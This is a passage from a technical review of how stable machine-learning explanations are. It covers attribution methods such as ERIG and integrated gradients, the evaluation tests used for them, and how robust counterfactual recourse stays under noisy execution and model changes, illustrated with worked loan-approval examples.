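Myana and colleagues try to build stability into the attribution method itself. Their entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG) follow the usual path from the baseline to the input, but divide each step's change in output, $\Delta f^{(k)}$, according to a softmax of the squared slopes $g_i^2$:

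$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\Delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

A high temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more equal, so a sudden jump in one slope has less effect. Myana and colleagues split the change in an attribution into one part from the model's output and another from the weights, and prove a bound on the second part that falls in proportion to $1/\tau$. The bound can't serve as a certificate for a large model, because it contains constants of the network that nobody can compute at that size.

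The measured gains are large, but their size depends heavily on the measure. On the ResNet101 network, max-sensitivity was 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.000086 for ERIG, a factor of about 8,000. Relative input stability, which divides the change in the attribution by the attribution's size and the relative size of the noise, fell from 30.3 to 1.07, a factor of 28. Compared with the best rival on each of six networks, ERIG improved the relative measure by a factor of 1.4 to 13. The gains are large partly because near-equal weights spread the output over a huge number of pixels, so each pixel's attribution is small and can only change by a small amount. All of these measures compare attribution values, so they don't show whether the same pixels stay ranked highest.

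Equalising the weights can attribute part of the output to a feature the model ignores. If the loan rule includes a third feature of this kind, the slopes are (1, −0.5, 0). With $\tau = 3$, the temperature that worked best on images, the weights are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. The applicant's shortfall of four points against the average applicant is then divided into −1.60 for income, −1.25 for debt and −1.15 for the unused feature, whereas integrated gradients give −2, −2 and 0. A lower temperature reduces the unused feature's share, though never quite to zero, and makes the attribution less stable.

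ERIG attributions add up to the difference in output. Sarpong and Commey list this property among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, and point out that a method with completeness built in passes it trivially. In tests that add or delete pixels in order of importance, ERIG performed about as well as the best competing method (0.44 per cent ahead on average), and its maps matched the outlines of objects about 24 per cent better. So the ranking seems to be informative even where the values are nearly equal. Both kinds of score fell when the temperature was raised above its best value.

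### Does the attribution depend on what the model learned?

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that naively minimising sensitivity leads to a constant explanation. Attribution maps can also fail in less obvious ways. For example, an edge detector draws a convincing outline of a bird whether or not the network has learned anything about birds.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes the procedure and applies it to a new model. The researcher replaces the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input, and compares the map with the original after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what those layers had learned.

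Recent results on the randomisation test differ by method and model. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that detects diseases in apple leaves. After the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's late feature maps, and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the last feature block was also randomised, and it fell to 0.32 only after several more layers were randomised. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a method called SplitLRP had a correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image network were randomised. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), by contrast, found that integrated gradients did fairly well on this test in a weather model, although earlier work had found that they did poorly.

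A map that fails the test may be stable for the wrong reason. Passing proves little, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass perfectly. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites known shortcomings of randomising the weights from the top layer down, and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

### Removing features and retraining

In a deletion test, the network's confidence may fall because an image with holes in it looks strange, whether or not the holes covered anything important. To address this, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They deleted the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset, trained a new network on the damaged images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular attribution methods did no better than deleting features at random.

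Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* and argue that the test was largely at fault. Suppose grey fur is evidence for "wolf" and against "dog", though some dogs are grey. The researcher deletes the fur from pictures of wolves, where it has a high positive score, but leaves it in pictures of grey dogs, where its score is negative. Grey fur now appears only on dogs, so a new network trained on the altered pictures can use it to recognise them. The network's accuracy stays high, so the attribution method does badly on the test even though it scored the fur correctly.

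Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-scoring features and delete the rest. To save computation and stay closer to the original model, they freeze its inner layers and retrain only the final classifier. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. In this test, integrated gradients ranked first on three small image datasets. On the larger ImageNet dataset, they did well for the ResNet50 network but were close to random for SwinT, a transformer. Adding noise and averaging the results restored their performance on SwinT and also gave the best method on ResNet50.

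Here smoothing improved an attribution's faithfulness score, whereas a simple trade-off between stability and faithfulness would have lowered it. The reason is less clear. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions can cancel along a straight path. For example, integrated gradients give both features zero for $(x_1-x_2)^2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). But if the noise only moves the points where the slopes are measured, the average slopes in this example are still zero, because the noise raises $x_1-x_2$ as often as it lowers it.

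Their choice of test is also somewhat circular. They expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would do best, and they count agreement with that expectation in favour of their tests. The tests delete features by setting them to the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which probably helps that method.

### Can an explanation tell two similar models apart?

An attribution that stayed the same for every model in a Rashomon set would be stable, but it would hide differences that matter to someone choosing between the models. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show that common quality scores also hide such differences. For example, if a score compares an explanation with a model's weights only by rank or sign, any explanation scores the same for two linear models with weights (0.7, 0.3)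 and (0.5, 0.3), although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. For each input, it finds the nearest other inputs in the dataset, measuring distance by those features alone, and takes a vote among the model's outputs for these neighbors. The explanation scores well if the vote matches the model's output for the original input. AXE uses only real data, so it needs no replacement values.

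Whoever controls a model can make its attributions misleading, so a stable attribution is not necessarily faithful. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE and other scores for rating explanations on models of credit and criminal justice whose decisions were known to depend on gender or race. AXE always rated explanations that named the true feature above those that named an irrelevant one. Two scores based on altering the inputs sometimes got this wrong, one in 3 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7.

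AXE also can't always detect when an explanation names a feature the model doesn't use. On the loan form that also asks for tax paid, tax predicts the model's output as well as income does, so an explanation naming the unused tax field scores just as highly. With two identical income fields, AXE can't distinguish a model that uses the first from one that uses the second. Rawal and colleagues accept this because they hold that explanations should ignore how a model behaves on inputs unlike the data. That principle is wrong for an applicant who wants to correct a mistake in one of the two fields and so needs to know which one the model uses.

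### How much faithfulness does stability cost?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and supported the result with experiments on six explanation methods. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, searched directly for the attribution that best balances faithfulness and robustness. They penalised differences between the attributions of similar inputs, and in one version measured unfaithfulness as the attribution's squared distance from the gradient.

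The sine function shows how this works. Its slopes at two neighbouring inputs are 11 and −9. Choose attributions $a$ and $b$ for them that minimise

$$(a-11)^2 + (b+9)^2 + \lambda(a-b)^2$$

The solution is $1 \pm 10/(1+2\lambda)$:

| Weight on robustness, $\lambda$ | Attributions | Difference between them | Distance of each from the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 and −9 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 and −4 | 10 | 5 |
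| 2 | 3 and −1 | 4 | 8 |
| Very large | 1 and 1 | 0 | 10 |

By this definition, every gain in robustness reduces faithfulness unless the function is linear. Tadesse and colleagues don't recommend one balance for everyone. They cite user studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model, while robust ones helped them predict what the model would do in other cases.

However, smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness when faithfulness is tested with larger changes to the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured an attribution's error in predicting how the output changes when the input does. As the smoothing radius for handwritten digits grew from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while the prediction error fell and then rose, so moderate smoothing improved both. Similarly, the smoothed slope of the sine function predicts the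 effect of a change of 0.1 far better than the raw slope does. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also found that a smoothing method slightly lowered some standard faithfulness scores but raised scores averaged over noisy inputs.

The figures that Myana and colleagues report for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients look more like a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. On all six networks, SmoothGrad had lower max-sensitivity but did worse when pixels were added or deleted in order of importance. For ResNet101, SmoothGrad had a max-sensitivity of 0.14 and an insertion score (higher is better) of 0.18, compared with 0.69 and 0.40 for integrated gradients. But SmoothGrad estimates slopes, while integrated gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline, so smoothing isn't the only difference between them. Cai and colleagues better isolate the effect of smoothing by comparing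 integrated gradients with and without noise, and they found that smoothing helped.

Averaging over retrained models also has a drawback, since Caraker and colleagues showed that it achieves stability by leaving some features tied. The easiest way to get a stable and faithful attribution may be to start from a more robust model. Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on that of the model, so a robust model gives robust explanations without extra work. In the 2019 experiments on digits, every explanation method had lower sensitivity and lower prediction error on a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs.

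As with the average of several models, a lender could also deploy the smoothed model. The explanation would then be faithful to the model making the decisions, but those decisions could be less accurate. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, models that averaged over inputs with half of the features masked kept most of their accuracy, but masking three quarters reduced it considerably more. Transformers lost less accuracy than the other networks, probably because their training already involves random masking.

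## Why does a small change in the input, or in carrying out the advice, break a counterfactual?

An attribution can change slightly and still be roughly right, but a counterfactual is a yes-or-no claim about one input. In the loan example, an income of 40 would get the applicant the loan, but at 39.99 the model still rejects her. Counterfactuals tend to be fragile because the usual methods look for the closest input that changes the model's decision, and that input lies exactly on the decision boundary.

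### Searching for the closest input

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual $x'$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the target output and $d$ is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving far from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the input instead. When the input settles, the researcher raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck at a point that no small step improves, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. Their distance adds up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which tends to leave most features unchanged.

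If the search for a counterfactual to the loan rule uses a target logit of 0 and measures distance as the unweighted sum of absolute changes, raising income by $a$ gives an objective of $\lambda(a-2)^2 + a$, which is smallest at $a = 2 - 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda$ at 1, 10 and 100, the search returns incomes of 39.5, 39.95 and 39.995, all of which the model still rejects. Software therefore has to aim slightly past the threshold or keep searching until the class changes.

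For any network with continuous inputs, the closest counterfactual lies on the boundary. If its logit were above zero, a short enough step back towards the original input would keep the logit above zero, because the logit changes continuously. That step would give a closer valid point, so the first point could not have been the closest. The argument fails for features that change in whole steps. For example, closing one loan account may take the score well past the threshold and happen to leave a margin.

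### The chance that imperfect advice still works

Suppose the applicant aims for the counterfactual but misses it by independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $s$ in every feature. Treat the boundary near the counterfactual as flat, and let the margin $m$ be the straight-line distance to it. Errors parallel to the boundary make no difference. The error perpendicular to it, $e$, is also Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and the counterfactual stays valid if $m + e \ge 0$. The probability is

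$$P(e \ge -m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

At the boundary, $m$ is 0, so the probability is 50 per cent however small the errors are. A probability of 95 per cent requires a margin of $1.645s$.

For the loan rule, the margin is the logit divided by the gradient's length, which is $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. If the applicant's errors in income and debt both have a standard deviation of 1, aiming for an income of 40 gets her the loan half of the time. A 95 per cent chance requires a logit of 1.84, which means an income of 41.84. The raise she needs almost doubles, from 2 to 3.84.

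Jiang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of robustness for counterfactuals:

| Kind | What varies | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | A slightly different model replaces the original | The counterfactual stays valid |
| Model multiplicity | Several equally accurate models exist side by side | The counterfactual is valid for several of them |
| Noisy execution | The person ends up near the counterfactual, not on it | The point she reaches is valid |
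| Input changes | A similar input takes the place of the original | The new counterfactual is similar to the old one |

The margin formula covers noisy execution. Jiang and colleagues report that, even for linear models, a counterfactual can be robust to noisy execution but not to changes in the model.

### Buying a margin

Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, introduce PROBE, a method that lets the applicant choose a target failure rate. PROBE estimates the failure rate from the margin formula and adds a penalty to the search whenever the estimate exceeds the target. They tested it on neural networks for three datasets, scaling every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and adding errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares PROBE, at a target of 35 per cent, with Wachter and colleagues' method and a worst-case method that Upadhyay and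 colleagues designed for model changes. Cost is the sum of absolute changes.

| Dataset | Wachter: failures, cost | PROBE: failures, cost | Worst-case: failures, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 50%, 0.30 | 35%, 1.43 | 0%, 19.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46%, 0.20 | 33%, 0.80 | 1%, 6.41 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 43%, 0.26 | 25%, 0.47 | found valid advice for only 6% of people |

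The failure rates for Wachter and colleagues' method are close to the 50 per cent that the formula predicts, but the sizes of the recommended changes are harder to explain. On a flat boundary, a 35 per cent failure rate requires a margin of only 0.039, which adds at most about 0.14 to the total change if there are 14 features, as in Adult. PROBE added 1.13, so either the boundary was far from flat or the search went much further than necessary. The worst-case method's advice probably lay outside the range of the data, since its total change averaged 19.8 and 14 features between 0 and 1 can change by 14 at most.

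A bent boundary can also make PROBE's estimate too optimistic. Suppose a lender requires both an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 20. For an applicant who fails both requirements, the closest counterfactual is at the corner where the two limits meet, and random errors there leave her approved only a quarter of the time. If she goes $1.645s$ past each limit, her chance of approval is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. PROBE's estimate is 95 per cent, because it uses the slope at a single point, which reflects only one of the limits.

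Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, found that PROBE's failure rates often exceeded the user's target. Their alternative, CROCO, uses an upper bound. Let $t$ be the probability of approval that an applicant must exceed. A noisy copy of the counterfactual fails only if the model gives it a refusal probability of at least $1-t$. If a share $\Gamma$ of the copies fail, they alone contribute at least $\Gamma(1-t)$ to the average refusal probability $\Theta$, so

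$$\Gamma \le \frac{\Theta}{1-t}$$

With $t = 0.5$, the failure rate is at most twice the average refusal probability. CROCO estimates that average from 500 copies and adds 0.1 for sampling error, so the bound holds with at least 99.9 per cent confidence.

In tests with 500 counterfactuals per setting, CROCO generally achieved lower failure rates than PROBE with smaller changes, so at least some of the extra change PROBE made was unnecessary. But CROCO's bound doubles the 0.1, so it can never fall below 20 per cent, and Guyomard and colleagues tested targets as low as 5 per cent. Reducing the 0.1 to 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 35,000 copies.

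*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews methods that return a region of valid inputs instead of one point. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) presents counterfactuals designed to keep the decision favourable when people deviate slightly from the advice. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) lets users request a level of model confidence, on the grounds that counterfactuals with higher confidence tend to be more robust.

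Confidence is only a rough guide to the margin, though. Multiplying the loan model's logit by ten changes none of its decisions, but raises its confidence at an income of 40.5 from 62 to 99.3 per cent. The margin there is still 0.45, so with errors of standard deviation 1 the advice works only 67 per cent of the time, as before.

### Similar people, different advice

The recorded input can also be wrong. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) requires an action to work for every plausible person near the recorded one. Suppose the applicant earns 37.9, not the recorded 38. The advice "earn 2 more" then takes her to 39.9 and fails, while "reach an income of 40" still works. If instead the error is in her debt, and she owes 20.5, both versions fail. When advice changes features by fixed amounts, an error at the start carries over unchanged to the end, so the margin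 formula applies again.

Robustness to input changes, as Jiang and colleagues define it, is a different requirement, that similar people get similar counterfactuals. This can be impossible if each person gets only one. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40 or savings of at least 10. Two applicants earn 38, one with savings of 8.1 and the other with 7.9. The closest counterfactual for the first is to save 1.9 more, and for the second it is to earn 2 more. However close their savings are, the advice differs as long as one has more than 8 and the other has less. Raising savings to 10 or income to 40 would get either applicant approved, so the simplest remedy is to give each of them both options. Jiang and colleagues describe a proof by Leofante and Potyka that sets of diverse counterfactuals can satisfy a relaxed form of the requirement.

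In practice, the search for a counterfactual also adds instability. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, attribute this to objectives with many local minima, random starting points and the algorithm's settings. Their method, CEMSP, is for features with a known normal range, such as medical measurements. It replaces an abnormal value with the nearest end of the normal range, so that a body mass index of 40 becomes 24.9, and finds every minimal set of such replacements that changes the prediction. For one patient predicted to have hepatitis C, it found four sets, all of which lowered the liver enzyme AST from 75 to 35.

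Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of small networks on one synthetic and two medical datasets, and measured the distance between the old and new sets of counterfactuals. CEMSP was the most consistent of six methods, and Wachter and colleagues' method was among the least consistent. A method designed to keep counterfactuals valid when the model changes also did poorly, because valid counterfactuals can still differ from one another. CEMSP is consistent largely because it moves abnormal values to the ends of their normal ranges, which are the same for every patient. It also assumes that moving a value into its normal range never makes the prediction worse, and it may recommend larger changes than the model requires.

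Getting similar advice matters less to an applicant than getting advice that works for her true values. In the 2026 test on incomplete inputs, even methods designed for robustness sometimes failed to give advice that worked for the true values.

### When is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Attackers find such inputs by solving the same problem of the smallest change that flips the output, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed that, with suitable settings, the two searches coincide on linear models. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, changes the input by

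$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

For the loan applicant this gives an income of 39.6 and a debt of 19.2, exactly the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance.

On an image, the same formula can give a change too small for a person to see, which is useless as advice. If a locally linear classifier gives each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image a weight of plus or minus 0.01, changing every value by less than two brightness levels can move the logit by 10, enough to reverse a confident decision.

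Researchers disagree about what separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial attack. Wachter and colleagues point to how distance is measured, since attacks usually make small changes to many pixels, while a useful explanation changes few features. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that Su and colleagues could fool networks on most images by changing a single pixel, which is the fewest possible but still explains nothing to a person.

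Wachter and colleagues also suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift object that such images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, but a printed picture can still be unlike anything in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues provide a better test. They compared a counterfactual method with an attack, both of which search only among the outputs of a generative model trained on real data. The two have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and hold no features fixed. Resemblance to real data therefore can't be the whole difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

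Browne and Swift's own answer is semantics, because income means something to a person and the brightness of a pixel does not. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives examples that count against a simple version of this answer. In one, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This is a trick, even though the number of pets is a meaningful feature. In another, a changed image of a handwritten digit shows that the network relies on the line at the lower left to tell a six from a five, which explains something although the input consists only of pixels. Browne and Swift could reply that the line as a whole has a meaning, but then someone has to decide which patterns of pixels count as meaningful.

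Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals mainly by the true label. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. Counterfactuals also have to be as close as possible to the original, while attackers can tolerate more distance. This distinction fits these examples well. Extra pets don't make anyone a better borrower and one pixel doesn't turn a dog into a cat, but removing the line really can turn a six into a five. The distinction is less helpful for many loan decisions, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. Browne and Swift go further and say such decisions have no truth independent of the algorithm.

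An input can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. "Two more pets would have got you the loan" is true of the model, and an engineer would want to know it. It fails only as advice, because getting the pets would exploit the model's mistake without making the applicant more creditworthy.

### Requiring counterfactuals to look real

In the earlier loan example, two fields on the form always contain the same income, and the model is $5x_1 - 4x_2$. If the model approves at a score of 40 and an applicant has 38 in both fields, the closest counterfactual raises only the first field, to 38.4. No real applicant has different values in the two fields, and the advice depends on weights that the training data left undetermined. A plausible counterfactual, one that resembles real data, has to raise both fields to 40. The total change is ten times as large, but a person could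 make it.

The choice of distance can also produce counterfactuals with impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would bring an above-average prediction down to average. With unscaled squared distance, and with race restricted to its two allowed values, the counterfactual for one student had a previous grade average of −1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread gave 3.5 instead, with a much lower entrance exam score.

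Jiang and colleagues report evidence that plausible counterfactuals vary less when the input changes. Some methods enforce plausibility by restricting the search to regions with many data points. Others search the internal coordinates of a generative model and convert the result back into an input. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model so that its counterfactuals are plausible and actionable, and also examines the model's resistance to adversarial attacks.

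However, a plausible counterfactual can still lack a margin. A real applicant could easily have an income of 40 and a debt of 20, yet that point lies exactly on the boundary.

### Can anyone promise the smallest change?

One run of the model can confirm that an income of 40 is enough, but confirming that no smaller change would work means ruling out every closer input. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review how hard this problem is in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. An algorithm can find the closest counterfactual efficiently for a single linear unit or a decision tree. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Adding a plausibility requirement can make the problem NP-complete even for a single unit.

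Even approximating the best counterfactual is hard. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective. This holds for networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs. They encoded a logic puzzle in the network, so that finding a good counterfactual would mean solving the puzzle.

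The result is less alarming for a lender that has approved applicants on file. With $d$ yes-or-no features, changing a rejected applicant's features to match any approved applicant's takes at most $d$ changes, and the closest counterfactual takes at least one. The lender therefore always has a valid counterfactual within a factor of $d$ of the minimum number of changes. With 20 features, though, that could mean advising 20 changes when one would be enough.

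These are also worst-case results, and most of them assume yes-or-no features. For continuous features, Artelt and colleagues say it is largely unknown how close popular gradient-based searches come to the optimum. For some networks, exact solvers can prove that a counterfactual is the smallest possible change, but for others they may take far too long. A lender can therefore generally tell an applicant that a change would be enough, but not that it is the smallest change that would be.

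Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of searching for the best one. This makes advice little worse, since the closest counterfactual would fail about half the time anyway when people carry it out imprecisely. It matters more for fairness research, where the closest-point definition remains popular, according to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). If one group appears to need larger changes than another, the model may be treating the groups differently, or the search may have stopped further from the minimum for the first group.

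## Does a counterfactual stay valid when the model changes?

Retraining can invalidate advice even if the applicant carries it out exactly. Take the loan form on which two fields always contain the same income, and measure each field as a distance from the average. Our applicant is at (−1, −1), the model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it approves any positive score. Here are three pieces of advice she might get:

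| Advice | Total change | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with (½, ½) | Score with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | −1 |
| (1.2, −1) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three models belong to the same Rashomon set, since they agree about everyone whose two fields match. The advice (0.1, −1) works for the weights (1, 0) but fails when the first field carries less than about 91 per cent of the weight. The advice (0.1, 0.1) raises the score by $0.1 \times (w_1 + w_2)$, so it works for every non-negative pair of weights that sums to one, but it requires twice the total change of raising the first field alone by 0.1.

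Distance alone doesn't provide this protection. The advice (1.2, −1) requires as much change as (0.1, 0.1) and has a far higher score under the current model, yet a model that gives the first field 40 per cent of the weight rejects it. But if the lender raised its threshold by 0.2, (0.1, 0.1) would fail, while (1.2, −1) would still work under the current weights.

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) prove that no counterfactual stays valid under every model change. For any counterfactual, someone can design a similar model that rejects it by altering the original model only at or around that input. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the changes it covers.

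### Bounded changes to the weights

The first method for this problem was ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), by Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. It looks for advice that works under the least favourable change $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x'),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x')$$

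The loss $\ell$ is small when the changed model approves $x'$, $c$ is the cost of changing the original input to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. ROAR starts from the original input and repeats two steps until the objective converges. It finds the change to the weights that most increases the loss for the current candidate, then moves the candidate slightly to reduce the loss and cost under that change.

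If each weight of a linear model can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the score of $x'$ falls by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|x'_i|$. Under the weights (1, 0), the advice $(a, -1)$ then has a worst-case score of $a - \varepsilon(a+1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.12 is enough to keep the worst-case score positive.

That advice still fails under (½, ½), because both weights have moved by 0.5. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 would add (½, ½) to the permitted set, but it would also add (½, −½), which gives a score of zero to everyone whose two fields agree. So a box around the weights can leave out models the lender might well train and include models nobody would use.

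For a neural network, ROAR works with a linear approximation near the input, usually from LIME, so its protection is only as good as that approximation. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that if the same loop is applied directly to a nonlinear model, the inner search may find only a local maximum. In that case, the loop guards against a model change that is not the worst one. Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much larger a change to the input robust advice requires. At 95 per cent confidence, however, one term of that limit is about 1.2 times the largest distance between any two points in the data, so the limit is very loose.

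Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, try to prove that no bad change exists, rather than search for one. They widen each weight $\theta$ into an interval $[\theta-\delta, \theta+\delta]$ and compute the lowest logit that any network in those intervals could give the candidate. If that logit is at least zero, every such network accepts the candidate. In the example with $\delta = 0.1$, the candidate (0.1, −1) fails because its score ranges from −0.01 to 0.21, while (0.12, −1) passes with a range of 0.008 to 0.232.

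With hidden layers, the calculation becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit records whether the unit is active. RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations) picks a nearby data point that passes this test. Jiang and colleagues also define a stricter condition, under which every changed network must still reject the original input. Without this condition, the applicant may make large changes to satisfy a new model that would have accepted her without them.

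### How many sampled changes are enough?

Exact certificates don't scale well. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether some permitted change to the model invalidates a counterfactual is NP-complete. Its method, APΔS, instead draws $n$ random changes from the permitted set and checks that the counterfactual stays valid under all of them.

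Suppose that less than a share $R$ of the permitted changes preserve validity. Each random draw then succeeds with a probability below $R$, and all $n$ succeed with a probability below $R^n$. If they do all succeed, we can say with confidence $1-R^n$ that at least a share $R$ of the changes preserve validity. For a confidence of $\alpha$, the number of draws must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln R}$$

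With $R = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.999$, the right-hand side is 1,378.1, so 1,379 draws are enough. Marzari and colleagues round down to 1,378, which makes no practical difference. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows quickly with the share $R$. Raising $R$ to 0.999 would take 6,905 draws.

The guarantee applies to typical changes, which affect the score much less than the worst ones because random shifts partly cancel. In a linear model with 100 features all equal to 1, changing every weight by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $100\varepsilon$, but a random change within the same limits typically moves it by about $6\varepsilon$. APΔS can therefore accept counterfactuals much closer to the boundary than a worst-case test would allow.

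Marzari and colleagues consider the worst-case tests too strict. They built counterfactuals with worst-case certificates on four datasets, retrained each network with twice as much data, and found that some weights had moved well beyond the certified limit. On one credit dataset, the largest shift was 1.28, against a limit of 0.05. All of the counterfactuals stayed valid, but the certificates can't have guaranteed this, because they don't cover shifts that large.

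### Reading stability off the current model

The distance the weights move is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections can change many weights substantially without changing any output. Decision trees can change their whole structure after retraining, so Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) avoid parameters altogether in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*. When they dropped a single row of training data from German Credit and retrained, between 7.5 and 27.2 per cent of counterfactuals became invalid, depending on the method.

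Their own method, RobX, draws $K$ random points $x_i$ from a Gaussian around the candidate and computes the mean of the model's outputs minus their standard deviation:

$$S(x') = \bar M - \sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(M(x_i)-\bar M\bigr)^2},\qquad \bar M=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}M(x_i)$$

A candidate passes if $S$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The score is high where the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood, and low near the boundary or where the outputs vary sharply. RobX starts from any existing counterfactual. If that counterfactual fails, RobX finds several nearby training points that pass, moves the counterfactual towards each in small steps until it passes, and returns the result closest to the original input.

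Dutta and colleagues also bound the risk for training points that pass. If the retrained models give such a point a probability above $\tau$ on average, with a standard deviation of at most $V$, then

$$\Pr(\text{rejection}) \le \frac{V^2}{V^2+(\tau-0.5)^2}$$

With $\tau = 0.7$ and $V = 0.1$, the risk is at most 20 per cent. But this bound assumes most of what it is meant to show, since it requires future models to be, on average, at least as favourable as the stability score. The point (1.2, −1) has a high score under the weights (1, 0), and one cannot tell from that score that a model with the weights (0, 1) would reject it.

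The movement towards real data may matter more than the score. For example, moving (0.1, −1) a third of the way towards a real applicant at (1, 1) gives (0.4, −0.33). The model with weights (½, ½) accepts that point, although the model with weights (0, 1) still rejects it.

In Dutta and colleagues' experiments, counterfactuals had to change the input more to survive retraining. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, only 18.7 per cent of one method's counterfactuals survived retraining on the other half of the training data. RobX raised this to 100 per cent, but the average total change rose from 0.19 to 1.55, though they describe the increase as slight. For another method, requiring a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5 raised survival from 29.5 to 98.9 per cent with a smaller total change than RobX needed (1.13 against 1.52), but the resulting points looked less like real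 applicants.

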